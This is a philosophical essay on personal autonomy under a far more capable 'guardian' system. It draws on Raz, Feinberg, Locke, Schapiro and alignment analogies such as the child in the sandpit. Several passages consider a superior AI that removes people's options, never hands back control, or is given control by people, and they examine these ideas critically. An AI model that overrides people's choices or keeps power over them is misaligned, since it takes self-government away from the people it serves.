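# Is a person still autonomous when a superior system sets the limits of choice?

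## What is being asked, and what do "freedom" and "autonomy" mean here?

A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when she directs her life by her own reasons and values. Moral and political philosophers disagree about what that requires, including how much autonomy a person keeps when someone wiser or stronger decides which options she may choose from.

A childproofed house is an everyday example of choice within limits set by someone else. Parents lock away the bleach, cover the sockets and put a gate across the stairs, then let the child do as it likes with what remains. The child really does choose, since nobody tells it which toy to pick up. But the parents decided beforehand what it could choose from, and the child had no say in that and may never notice.

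Now suppose the people in the house are competent adults, and a system outside it is far more capable than any of them. The system, which might be a government, a board of experts or a machine, removes the options it judges too dangerous for the residents and lets them choose among the rest. Do the residents still run their own lives? One could quickly answer yes, because they choose all day long and nobody overrules them, or no, because the system decided what they could choose from. Both answers depend on the words "free" and "autonomous", which each have several meanings, so we need to distinguish those meanings first.

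### Freedom of action, freedom of the will, agency, autonomy

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) helps to distinguish these. A woman driving through town turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. There are no roadblocks, and nobody forces her either way. However, she is addicted to cigarettes and desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes, and she knows the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about a great deal. She would love to be rid of the urge.

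The driver had freedom of action, which depends on what the world outside her permits, because every road was open and would have been open whatever she wanted. Freedom of the will concerns the choosing itself. If her urge was so strong that she could not have decided to head for the station, she lacked freedom of the will even though the roads were open.

Agency requires less than freedom or autonomy. An agent is someone who initiates her own actions, and the driver does this when she turns the wheel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) says that initiating her own actions gives a person a kind of authority, because nobody else can start them for her. Yet she can have this authority without real control, as a head of state can hold office while other people make the decisions.

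The driver seems to lack autonomy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires and values that move a person to act are independent and authentically hers. Accounts of autonomy therefore tend to require both competence (rational thought, self-control, no systematic self-deception) and authenticity, meaning that the person acts on desires that are in some sense her own. Most of the disagreement is about what that sense is. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction are the standard threats to autonomy, but not on why. On some accounts, an addict who doesn't object to her addiction is autonomous, even though she could not resist it if she tried.

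The system outside has clearly taken away some of the freedom of action of the adults in the house. Whether it has also taken away their autonomy is a separate question, because autonomy means governing oneself, and that does not guarantee many options. Even a person with every option open can fail to govern herself, for instance if someone else has planted the wants she acts on.

Limiting a person's option set, the actions or ways of life she could in fact take up, is different from shaping what she picks from that set or what she wants in the first place. A boundary-setter is whichever person, institution or machine decides which options to remove. It can limit her options without shaping her choices or wants. It can also do both, and she may find it hard to tell the two apart.

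### What the word "autonomy" can refer to

Even with freedom set to one side, "autonomy" remains ambiguous. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four senses of it:

1. A capacity: the ability to govern oneself, which rests on the ability to make rational choices.
2. A condition: actually governing oneself, as opposed to merely being able to.
3. An ideal: the traits of character that a person would have if she governed herself admirably.
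4. A right: sovereign authority over one's own life, on the model of a state's authority over its territory.

The capacity for self-government is the basis of the other three, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), and an agent who exercises it effectively is in the condition of self-government. But a person can have some of the four without the others. Feinberg's example is an unwilling slave, who may have both the capacity for self-government and the right to it but does not govern himself. The capacity and the condition also come in degrees, but the right, as Feinberg understood it, does not, so a foolish adult above a minimum threshold of competence holds it as fully as a wise one.

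Because "autonomy" can mean a capacity, a condition or a right, the question "is she still autonomous?" can be answered both yes and no without contradiction. A system that sets limits might infringe a resident's right on the first day while leaving her capacity unchanged. Or it might let that capacity weaken over thirty years in which she never has to judge a danger for herself. From here on, unless the text says otherwise, "autonomy" means the condition defined at the head of this section, governing one's own life by one's own reasons and values.

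Perhaps nobody meets the ideal of being maximally authentic and free of every distorting influence, so showing that people under a boundary-setter fall short of it proves little. Christman separates this ideal from basic autonomy, the modest status of someone who can answer for what she does, speak on her own behalf and make up her own mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as having it, unless they suffer from debilitating pathologies or live under oppressive and constricting conditions. This test is sensible for ordinary life, but it helps less with the adults in the house, because the dispute is about whether their conditions are oppressive and constricting.

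Autonomy can be local, a feature of one action or one part of life, or global, a feature of the whole person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* draws this distinction between single actions and agents as a whole. The usual example is a smoker who cannot stop but is otherwise as self-governing as anyone. A resident of the childproofed house might similarly have no say over a few matters and full control of everything else. Conversely, a person could make each choice about her work, her friends and her breakfast autonomously while someone else set the overall direction of her life.

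(Kant used "autonomy" for something narrower, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. The subject here is personal autonomy, which covers any part of a life and does not require that the person choose morally.)

### Three ideas of political freedom

Political philosophers mostly treat "freedom" and "liberty" as the same word, and they have three main rival ideas of what it names.

Negative liberty is the absence of interference. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1959) called a person free in this sense to the degree that no other human being obstructs what she could otherwise do. Her negative liberty grows with the area in which others leave her alone.

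In Berlin's account, positive liberty is being one's own master, so it depends on who or what controls a person's life. The term is hard to define more briefly because, as Michael Garnett complains in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition*, writers have used it for many different goods, including usable options, collective self-rule and psychological self-government.

Republican freedom is the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone holds an arbitrary or uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if the holder never uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone but who are still unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026), the leading modern defender of the idea, traces it to the Roman contrast between a slave and a free citizen.

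Of these, positive liberty in its individual, psychological form is closest to autonomy, and some writers use the two terms interchangeably. The others still matter, because a person's negative liberty determines how much room she has to act on her values, and some philosophers hold that nobody who lives at another's mercy can be self-governing at all.

### Paternalism

Parents put up the stair gate for the child's own sake. Treating an adult the same way is paternalism, which Peter Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) describes as acting for another person's good without that person's consent. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. The act must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person must not have consented, and the only reason for the act must be a belief that it will promote the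 person's welfare, interests, values or good.

Under the last condition, the system outside the house is not being paternalistic if it removes an option because that option endangers the neighbours, whether or not the removal is right. The definition also does not imply that paternalism is bad. Dworkin prefers to define the term without a moral judgment, if possible, and to argue about justification afterwards.

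Dworkin finds the condition about interference the hardest to pin down, and his puzzle case closely resembles the childproofed house. A wife hides her sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot take them. She has not threatened him or lied to him, and the pills are hers. Dworkin leaves open whether she has interfered with his liberty or autonomy. Pettit's definition would probably settle the question. He says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, say), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If taking the pills was an option and hiding them removed it, the wife interfered, however kind her motive. Someone who thinks of interference as bullying or force will hesitate to agree, and will also hesitate to say that a system interferes when it simply arranges the world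 so that certain things cannot happen.

### The guardian case

The childproofed house is too vague to test theories on, so the rest of the discussion uses a more exact version. It is a device made for this reference and comes from no existing literature. A community of competent adults has eight ways of life open to it. A far more capable system, the guardian, judges two of the eight too dangerous and removes them, so that nobody can take them up any longer. Six remain. The case has five variants:

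- Variant A, limits only. The guardian removes the two options by fixed, published rules and does nothing else.
- Variant B, correction. The guardian sets the limits and also offsets the results of people's choices, so that things turn out as it planned.
- Variant C, steering. The guardian sets the limits and also arranges defaults, information and framing so that people usually pick what it prefers.
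- Variant D, formation. The guardian sets the limits and also brings people up so that they never want what it removed.
- Variant E, residents' control. The guardian sets the limits, and the people living under them can effectively contest, change or abolish them.

B, C and D each add an activity to A. E changes who makes the final decision and does not specify what the guardian does. E could be combined with any of the others (a community might vote to have itself steered), but the effect of control is easier to see when nothing else varies.

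Pettit's list of interferences fits some variants better than others. All five variants remove options. Correction also comes close to replacing one option with another, because an option consists partly of its consequences. Steering can become misrepresentation, depending on how the guardian frames the options. Formation fits worst, because a guardian that shapes people's wants acts on the chooser and need not change any of the six remaining options.

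Each later section tests the main accounts of autonomy and freedom against one variant, or against one justification a guardian might offer for its limits.

### Why there is no single answer yet

The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom has the same three parts: a person, the obstacles that person is free from, and what that person is free to do or become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the driver. Someone who calls her free probably means that a woman with all her actual desires faces no external barrier to doing whatever she might want. Someone who calls her unfree means that her rational self faces an internal barrier to carrying out her real plans. The two may agree on every fact about the drive, but they fill in the three parts differently and will misunderstand each other until they say how.

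The guardian case also leaves details open, including which ways of life the guardian removes. Knowing that it removes two out of eight tells us very little, because the number of options depends on how we distinguish them. Pettit points out that writing to a newspaper by letter and writing to it by email are one option, unless the difference matters to the writer or conventionally counts as mattering. If the two lost ways of life closely resemble two that remain, the residents have lost almost nothing. If one of them was the only religious life available, the residents have lost far more, even though the count is the same. Feinberg thought the most basic part of the right to autonomy was the right to decide how to live, and his examples were choices like career, marriage, church and children.

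It also matters what the guardian does besides limiting options. Suppose two communities have the same six options, one under variant A and the other under variant D. An inspector who listed what people could do would find no difference between them. To find one, he would have to ask the residents how they came to want what they want, and even then the residents of D might honestly report that nobody had ever stopped them from doing what they wanted.

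The remaining blank is who controls the guardian. Berlin insisted that "Who governs me?" is logically distinct from the question of how far government interferes with me. Two guardians might remove the same two options, for the same reasons and under the same published rules, while only one community could repeal those rules next week. The accounts disagree about whether the community that cannot repeal them is less autonomous or only worse off in some other respect. Someone who immediately says the residents are autonomous may be picturing variant A with two trivial losses, while someone who immediately says they are not may be picturing something nearer D, or a guardian that nobody can dismiss.

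## What does the childproofing analogy show, and where does it break down?

The analogy rests on an ordinary observation: a toddler who drinks bleach may never choose anything again. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. A child in a house that its parents have made safe really chooses what to do there.
2. The parents removed only the options that would have ended or crippled the child's ability to choose later.
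3. Over its whole life, the child is better able to govern itself without those options than with them.
4. So limits set by someone else can protect a person's autonomy.
5. Adults under a far more capable system are in the child's position, because the system sees dangers that they cannot see.
6. So a system that removed only options of this kind would protect the autonomy of adults.

The first four steps are about children, and with some qualifications they are right. Most of the trouble comes in at step 5.

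### The child in the sandpit

Debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want or ought to want, use the example of a child playing in a sandpit. A parent built the sandpit and watches over it. If the child digs up a shard of glass, the parent takes it away, but otherwise the child plays as it likes.

The example challenges an assumption behind much alignment work, that people will convey their instructions, preferences or values to a powerful AI, which will then bring about what they want. It would be odd for a parent to find out how the child wanted the sand arranged and then take over the digging. The parent removes the glass because it threatens the child's own agency in a way the child cannot yet take into account. Later the parent helps the child learn to handle sharp things, and eventually withdraws from the child's life altogether, so that over the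 long run agency passes to the child.

A related proposal uses parenthood as the general model for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A good parent gives children safe places to make small mistakes, withdraws support as they become competent, respects values that differ from the parent's own and puts the children's lives first. The proposal reverses the more familiar picture of humanity as the parent and AI as the child, because children usually replace their parents. Its description of a good parent is fair, but it doesn't explain why a superior system would behave like one or why adults should have a parent.

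In both versions, the parent removes dangers but also teaches the child and then leaves. The guardian in variant A (limits only) doesn't teach or leave.

### Choosing within a range

In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Tamar Schapiro describes a father who asks his two-year-old daughter which pyjamas she would like to wear on a cold night. If she insists on a thin pair, he will explain why they won't keep her warm, and if that fails he will make her wear something else. Schapiro thinks he shows her real respect by asking. But he also treats her say as a privilege he grants, even when she picks a warm pair, because he would have overruled her if she had insisted on the thin one. If he did the same to his wife, she would rightly complain that he was treating her like a child.

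The daughter does choose, as the first premise says, but her choice stands only while her father approves of it. Nobody would call her autonomous for making such a choice. The argument claims that limits protect the autonomy she will have later, which is easy to forget when applying the analogy to adults. Someone who uses it to show that the residents under the guardian are still self-governing has changed the conclusion.

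### What counts as glass?

Much of what parents forbid would not end or cripple a child's later choices. Thin pyjamas, for example, would just make her cold. The argument for keeping bleach from a child therefore cannot justify a rule about pyjamas, and a guardian that relies on this argument has to show that every option it removes could, like bleach, end or cripple later choices.

That is harder to show for a way of life than for a bottle under the sink. High-altitude mountaineering kills some of the people who take it up and gives the rest a life they value. Adults also close off their own later choices on purpose, for example by taking monastic vows or having children, and we normally consider this part of running a life.

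Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) helps to explain why the same loss matters differently for a child. A toddler cannot yet exercise the right to choose a religion or a career, but adults can violate that right in advance by removing the choice before she is old enough to make it. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust" because others must protect them until the child can exercise them. Parents who lock up the bleach are protecting these rights, but parents can also violate them. Feinberg discussed Amish parents in the United States who took their children out of school after the eighth grade to prepare them for Amish life, making most other ways of life harder for them to enter.

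The right to an open future gives the guardian only limited support. That right preserves children's options until they are old enough to choose for themselves. The residents are already adults, so the guardian is not saving the missing options for their later selves. Permanently removing two of the eight ways of life also closes part of the future of children born in the community afterwards. The guardian could defend this only by showing that those two ways of life would have closed off more.

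### Does knowing better make someone a parent?

Step 5 has a long political history. Sir Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century English royalist, derived the authority of kings from the authority of fathers, and John Locke wrote against him. In *Of Paternal Power*, the sixth chapter of his *Second Treatise* (1690), Locke agrees that parents rule their children and that children need them to. In his view, turning a child loose before it can guide itself by reason abandons it to a state as wretched as an animal's rather than making it free.

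Locke sets strict terms for this rule, however. It comes from the parents' duty of care and covers only the discipline that makes children healthy, capable and useful to themselves and others. He compares it to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off. Parents must also answer for how they use it, since Locke held that children are God's workmanship, not their parents'.

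Locke even has a version of the stair gate. He writes that a law that "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices" hardly deserves to be called confinement. The guardian could cite this in its defense, but Locke is talking about the law of reason, which binds only people who can know it, and he adds that freedom means not being subject to another's arbitrary will. His chapter on slavery, which opens Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 04-06*, says that free people under government live by a standing rule common to all of them, made by a legislature they have consented to. Variant A has a standing rule, but the people under it have not given that consent.

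By Locke's test of who needs a guardian, the residents would not count as children just because the guardian is more capable than they are. A person passes the test once she can understand the rules she lives under and keep within them, however much cleverer somebody else may be. Locke does leave some adults under the care of others for life, namely those who never acquire enough reason to know the law. He also grants that ability and merit raise some people above the common level, but he denies that this gives them any jurisdiction over the rest.

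Kant was harsher in his 1793 essay on theory and practice. He called a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children the greatest despotism imaginable, because they must wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy. He was describing a benevolent ruler, so a guardian's good intentions don't answer his objection. But the objection applies to limits imposed for people's own happiness, not to limits that protect other people.

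Locke and Kant both say that children lack reason. Schapiro points out that this can mean either that children choose badly or that their choices, good or bad, are not yet their own.

Schapiro argues that if we think adults may make their own mistakes, we cannot justify authority over children by pointing to their bad choices. An injured adult may refuse treatment that would save her life, even if refusing is foolish. Others may offer her help but not impose it. If poor judgment were enough to justify control, anyone could take charge of people whose judgment was worse than their own.

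Schapiro argues that parents have legitimate authority over a child because the child causes her actions without yet being their author. Her beliefs and desires move her to act, but she has not yet established a standpoint of her own from which to accept some impulses, reject others and answer for the result. A parent who overrules her therefore does not take away authority she already has. Schapiro compares the child to a friend who, during a severe depression, sets out to quit a job she normally finds satisfying. You would be entitled to trick the friend out of quitting only if you believed that, because of her illness, the decision was not really hers, and not merely that it was a mistake.

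One objection to Schapiro is that we decide whether a twelve-year-old may drive by asking whether she is likely to crash, not whether the crash would truly be her own doing. Schapiro replies that a child's skill settles which freedoms adults should grant her once they are entitled to decide, but does not give them that entitlement.

If this is right, the guardian's superiority has no bearing on whether the residents' choices are their own, however much better it is than they are at predicting which ways of life end in disaster. Robert Noggle writes in *Special Agents* (2002) that the relationship in which we routinely place children would count as paternalistic oppression if we placed adults in it.

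Mark Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, doubts that Schapiro can draw such a clean line between children and adults. Schapiro's earlier article *What is a child?* (1999) describes adolescents as people in search of themselves, whose selves are not yet fully formed. Schroeder observes that many people in their twenties and some technology executives in their forties are also in search of themselves. If that search is a reason to overrule a teenager, it seems to be a reason to overrule these adults too.

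Schroeder therefore focuses on the relationship between parent and child rather than the child's status. On this account, paternalism means treating someone as though you were their parent, which is objectionable when you are not. Parents may overrule young children because they are committed to influencing them far into the future, and so help form the self whose choices will later count as the child's own.

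Schroeder's seven-year-old daughter once asked for help writing a book. It would probably have been a passing fancy, but Schroeder kept the project going with pressure and the treat of a later bedtime, and before long she was pressing Schroeder to find the time. A parent who does this is betting that the child will come to want the activity. Earl Woods, who introduced his son Tiger to golf before Tiger was two and pushed him through years of practice, may have been right. Other golfing fathers are wrong, and they may have acted against their children's autonomous wishes.

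Schroeder's account protects most adults about as much as Schapiro's does, since hardly anyone stands to them as a parent stands to a small child. A superior machine might be an exception. A system that accompanied people from birth, stayed with them for life and was committed to influencing them well would come close to Schroeder's description of a parent, and the account might then permit it to overrule them a good deal. The permission would depend on the system having formed the people it overruled, so this is a case of variant D (formation) and doesn't support variant A. Schroeder also accepts that parents can use this influence to instil distorted values, or to make children content with a low place in a hierarchy.

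### Will the child grow up?

The guardian might accept all of this and say that it is acting as a parent only temporarily. That defense depends largely on whether the residents will ever be ready to do without it.

Critics of the sandpit analogy answer that humanity, unlike children, may never grow up. Parents have good reason to expect their children to become adults, because we have seen it happen so many times. We have no comparable evidence that adults will become fit to run the world. People have been calling for more wisdom since they began to write, and any improvement in their behavior may owe more to better material conditions, or to institutions that restrain them, than to greater wisdom. On this view, a guardian that cared about results would never hand over control, because it would always expect to govern better than people would.

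Defenders of the analogy reply that a few people have already made some progress towards being fit to live without a guardian, and that others could follow. They think the guardian should keep a safe space open in the meantime and gradually withdraw as people become ready, however long that takes, but stay permanently if they never do.

That last clause is a large concession. For the people living there now, a guardian that stays until they pass a test it designed is hard to distinguish from one that stays permanently. It would be better to let the residents decide about its departure once they have grown wiser, instead of settling the matter in advance, but somebody would still have to decide when they are wise enough to be asked.

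It is also unclear what growing up would mean for humanity. Anca Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, traces to Aristotle the view that children are unfinished adults. Whether or not that is a good account of childhood, we can compare children with finished adults, but we have no finished humanity to compare the present one with.

Childhood also ends within a single life, so the person who put up with the stair gate later gets to use the stairs. If the community needs two hundred years to mature, a resident who is born and dies in the first hundred lives under the limits and never reaches the adulthood that was supposed to justify them. The promise of a later adulthood doesn't make the third premise, which compares whole lives, true of her, though it may be true of her great-grandchildren.

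Parents were also once children, so they know roughly what a child's life is like from the inside. Conitzer's *Ant Aligned Humans* considers a more distant relationship, in which humans serve ants by doing what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is best for them. But an ant's concepts may be too limited to offer useful guidance. If the distance between the guardian and the residents is anything like that, what the guardian considers a crippling danger may not be anything the residents would recognise as one.

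So far the analogy has left out the world outside the sandpit. While the child plays, other people are building factories and armies and claiming resources, and the child will inherit nothing unless the parent secures a share. Unless the outside powers coordinate very strongly, the guardian has to acquire wealth and power on the residents' behalf and hand them over later. Some alignment researchers think the central problem is building a system that is both competent and motivated to do this, and that acquiring wealth and power for the residents should be little harder for the system than acquiring them for itself.

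Even so, the guardian can no longer just remove hazards like glass in the sand, and it may be most powerful just when it should give up control. Locke's guardians were subject to English law, which set the age of freedom at twenty-one, or sooner in some cases, and provided a tutor if the father died without naming one. A superior system has no such law above it unless people make one and can enforce it.

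Some writers would not require the superior system to promise to step back. An essay published by Forethought argues for handing over to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, because such AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people, better at making decisions and quicker to deal with the hard choices of an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway progress in AI. That might turn out well, but the childproofing analogy can't justify it, because childproofing is meant to last only until the child grows up, and this handover has no such limit.

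In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a power of this kind without machines. He described a vast, mild government that sees to its citizens' security and pleasures and covers their lives with a mesh of small rules. It would resemble a father's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in childhood for good. It seldom forces anyone to act. The citizens elect it, and they console themselves for having guardians by thinking that they chose them.

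### When the analogy holds

The childproofing analogy can apply to adults only if the limits are temporary, are meant to help people grow, and are set by someone or something accountable to others. Variant A guarantees none of these conditions.

The limits are temporary only if someone other than the guardian controls the date or test that ends them. A parent who alone decided when a child was grown up could postpone that day forever. A fixed age of majority prevents this, though it suits some children badly. A guardian could accept a similar rule, such as one that ends each limit after ten years unless the residents renew it.

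Schapiro holds that adults earn their authority over children only by using it both to protect the children's interests and to develop their ability to govern themselves. A kind parent who keeps a child dependent has therefore not earned that authority. In a passage Schapiro quotes from *On Education*, Kant says we must prove to the child that we restrain it so that it can one day be free. As far as possible, parents should also give reasons in the form of principles that the child could later adopt. According to PLATO's *What is a child*, a summary of Schapiro's earlier article, play is also part of this development, because children "try on" selves and so learn what it is like to speak in their own voices.

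This is awkward for a guardian that removes two ways of life completely, because people do not learn to handle a danger they never meet. The parent at the sandpit eventually lets the child hold something sharp. The guardian could similarly let some residents try the forbidden ways of life on a small scale, with help at hand, and return the options if those residents coped.

Locke's parents answered to God, and modern parents answer to courts, to relatives and eventually to their grown children, though whether children remain dominated even so is disputed. The natural candidates to hold the guardian answerable are the residents, as in variant E (residents' control). They could judge it even though it sees dangers they cannot, provided that it did not control all the evidence. Patients dismiss doctors who know far more medicine than they do, because of broken promises, explanations that don't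 add up and treatments that leave them worse off. Tocqueville's citizens could vote on who their guardian was, but that is not enough. Residents must also be able to change the rules and take back an option that the guardian still thinks they should not have.

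## Does having fewer options make a person less autonomous?

Variant A (limits only) leaves the residents with six ways of life instead of eight, but it is less clear that it makes them less autonomous. Some philosophers think autonomy depends only on a person's psychology, meaning how well she reasons and whether she stands behind her own desires. On that view, variant A does not reduce autonomy, because the guardian has not interfered with anyone's mind. But the view implies the same about a guardian that removed seven of the eight ways of life, and few people would call its residents self-governing.

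The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that autonomy needs options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. Variant A doesn't affect the residents' mental abilities, so it could reduce their autonomy only by leaving them too few options or making them less independent.

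### The pit and the island

Raz used two stories to explain what he meant by an adequate range of options. In the first, the Man in the Pit, a man falls down a hole and stays there for the rest of his life, unable to climb out or call for help. He has enough food to stay alive, and once he gets used to the place he doesn't suffer, but he can hardly move. He can decide only when to eat, when to nap and which itch to scratch.

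In the other story, the Hounded Woman lives on a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her stamina, ingenuity and willpower. She never gets the chance to do or even think about anything except escaping.

The man makes plenty of choices, but they are all trivial, so he has no influence over the course of his life. The woman's choices matter a great deal, but the animal has left her with only one aim, survival, and any option except the best escape route is likely to kill her. Raz concluded that an adequate range of options must cover large matters as well as small ones, that the options must really differ from each other, and that the need to survive must not determine most of a person's choices.

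Steven Wall's *Autonomy and Options* answers the objection that the man's real trouble is that he hates the pit. Wall imagines someone who has no significant options but happens to have the life she would have chosen. She is content, yet she has no control over whether she gets what she wants. He also imagines a person who weighs several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one she ever had. She would feel that her choice had lacked something, although she reasoned exactly as she would have with real alternatives. I think these cases count convincingly against the view that autonomy depends only on what happens in a person's mind.

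The residents under variant A are in a very different position from the man in the pit, because six ways of life can easily include large choices as well as small ones. The guardian might even cite the Hounded Woman in its defence, since people it protects from mortal danger can think about something other than survival. This would be a good argument for removing the animal that hunts her, but it is a much weaker one for removing high-altitude mountaineering, because mountaineers choose their danger and can stop.

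### How much is enough?

If autonomy needs only an adequate range of options, and six ways of life are adequate, then losing the other two does not make the residents less autonomous. Much therefore depends on what counts as adequate. Raz called this an "enormously difficult problem" and offered a rough test. People have innate drives to move about, use their senses, exercise their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. An adequate range lets a person exercise all of these throughout her life and lets her decline to develop any of them.

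Wall objects that the Old Order Amish would pass this test, although their community gives its members few ways to live. A longer list of drives might answer this objection. But Wall also points out that people differ, so a range that suits most residents may contain nothing that suits a particular resident. We would have to consider each resident separately, which a guardian that publishes a single rule for everybody has not done.

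Adequacy faces a further difficulty because extra options may make a person more autonomous even when they already have enough. Suppose Henry has enough options to be autonomous, and we could give him another that would engage him. Wall thinks concern for his autonomy still gives us a reason to do so. Schmidt's *Do we have too much choice?* (2025) gives the example of someone with a passion for dancing who wins the lottery and no longer needs a wage. Her desires are no more her own than before, but she can now build her life around them. If extra options can add to autonomy in this way, removing them can reduce it. So the residents might still be autonomous, but less so than they were.

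Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it in pursuit of the good, so the ideal requires only morally acceptable options. On this view, a guardian that removed two wicked ways of life would take nothing of value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz's claim is too strong, and Wall gives reasons to agree. A person may exercise her autonomy by deliberately turning down a bad option. Wall also discusses the painter Gauguin, who in Bernard Williams's version of the story abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, and Gauguin has no right to demand the opportunity, but without it he could not lead the life he has built around his art. In any case, the guardian removed its two ways of life because they were dangerous, and a dangerous life need not be wicked or worthless.

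### Ranking option sets by counting

A different approach gives up on finding a threshold and tries to measure how much freedom of choice a set of options offers. The obvious method is to count them. In 1990 two economists showed that anyone who accepts three innocent-looking principles has to do exactly that. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared finite sets of options. Write A ≽ B for "A offers at least as much freedom as B", A ≻ B for "A offers more", and A ~ B for "they offer the same". The comparisons have to be transitive, meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The three principles, or axioms, are these:

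1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** For any options x and y, {x} ~ {y}. A person with only one option has no freedom of choice, whichever option it is.
2. **Simple expansion monotonicity.** For any two different options, {x, y} ≻ {x}. Having two options is better than having one of them alone.
3. **Strong independence.** If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change how they compare.

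*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives a short proof. For two pairs with no options in common, {a, b} and {c, d}, the first axiom gives {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both sides gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both sides gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. So {a, b} ~ {c, d}. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size tie.

When two sets differ in size, the larger one always offers more freedom. Suppose the eight ways of life are numbered 1 to 8 and the guardian removes 7 and 8. By the second axiom, {6, 7} ≻ {6}. Adding 1 to 5 to both sets shows that the first seven offer more freedom than the first six, and the same steps show that all eight offer more than the first seven. Therefore A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many members as B.

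Under this ranking, variant A reduces the residents' freedom of choice regardless of which two ways of life are removed. Few people accept this, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle "naive". The theorem is useful mainly because anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the axioms (or transitivity).

The economist Amartya Sen rejects the first axiom. Suppose I want to walk home from the office. In one case I may only hop home on one leg, and in the other I may only walk. The axiom treats me as equally free in both cases because each offers one option. Sen thinks this is absurd, because how much effective freedom I have depends partly on what I want. The same reasoning casts doubt on the second axiom, since letting someone who can already walk home hop as well seems to add nothing to her freedom. Counting options also ignores how similar they are, so a near-copy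 of another option counts for as much as something quite new.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had tried to do better by asking what reasonable people in the chooser's position might prefer. They called an option significant in a set if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. On their proposal, adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one leaves it the same. This conflicts with the first axiom, as Sen's example shows. Every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, so adding walking to {hop} increases freedom ({walk, hop} ≻ {hop}), while adding hopping to {walk} leaves it the same ({walk, hop} ~ {walk}). It follows that {walk} ≻ {hop}, but under the first axiom the two sets offer equal freedom. Anyone who counts only significant options therefore has to accept that one good option can offer more freedom than one bad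 one.

I think that is worth accepting, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. If the guardian does, it can declare that no reasonable person would take up such a dangerous way of life, and its limits will then appear to take away nothing that matters. Mountaineers are reasonable by most ordinary standards, so an honest guardian would have to count their preferences as reasonable.

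### Is there value in having options as such?

In *A Measure of Freedom*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (1999) argues that an option can matter even if it isn't worth having for itself, contrary to what Sen's criticism might suggest. He thinks freedom also has non-specific value, which doesn't depend on what the particular options are. Carter compares freedom with money, which we want both to buy particular things and because it will help us get whatever we turn out to want later. Freedom is similarly useful to people who don't know what they will come to value, so we can have reason to keep an option open without being able to say what we would use it for.

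If Carter is right, the residents have lost something even if none of them wants either of the missing ways of life. But this argument depends on people not knowing what they will want later, and the guardian knows far more than the residents do. If it could reliably predict that none of them would ever want those two lives, there would be less reason to keep them open as insurance.

Other arguments for having options do not depend on ignorance in this way. Schmidt mentions that people learn from watching others live differently and express themselves through what they choose. Schmidt also cites Thomas Hurka's argument that agency requires being able to reject options. On this view, a resident who would never have climbed a mountain still loses something when climbing is no longer an option, because she can no longer choose not to do it.

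Removing an option also removes its combinations with others. If residents could combine any two ways of life, the guardian's cut from eight to six would reduce the possible pairs from 28 to 15. They would lose a quarter of the ways of life but nearly half of the pairs.

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) challenges these views by arguing that an extra option can make a person worse off. Dworkin rejects the assumption, described in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, that an extra option can't do this because you can always ignore it. More options take time and effort to compare, and a person who could have chosen otherwise is responsible for what she chose. One of his cases concerns prenatal testing. Once parents can learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome and can legally end the pregnancy, having the child becomes much more a matter of choice. Even parents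 who would never have considered ending the pregnancy can then be asked why they didn't.

Schmidt replies that such cases show only that more choice is sometimes worse for someone, not that a society would do better with less. Evidence that people suffer from too much choice is also weak. One review of 50 studies found an average effect of practically zero, with harm in some studies and benefit in others. A person who finds eight ways of life bewildering can also ask an adviser for a shortlist and still keep the other options. So the burden of choosing rarely justifies a guardian in removing options. The prenatal case is harder because the option does harm just by being available, so a shortlist wouldn't help.

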